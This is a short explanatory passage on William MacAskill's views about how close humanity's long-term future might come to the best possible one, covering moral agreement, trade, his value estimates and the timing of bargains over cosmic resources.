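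MacAskill thinks the most likely way to get close to the best possible future is a combination of partial moral agreement and trade. But he personally estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is only about 5 to 10 percent of the best possible. He is more confident that it is above 1 percent, at least if we leave aside futures with enormous amounts of suffering.

The timing of a deal would matter too. People who bargain before they become immensely rich may settle for things they can have enough of, such as comfort and safety. Once they have those, they may want every additional galaxy, which makes a deal harder. But people who bargain early would act on roughly the values they now report in surveys, and might give away something they would later care about more than anything they kept.
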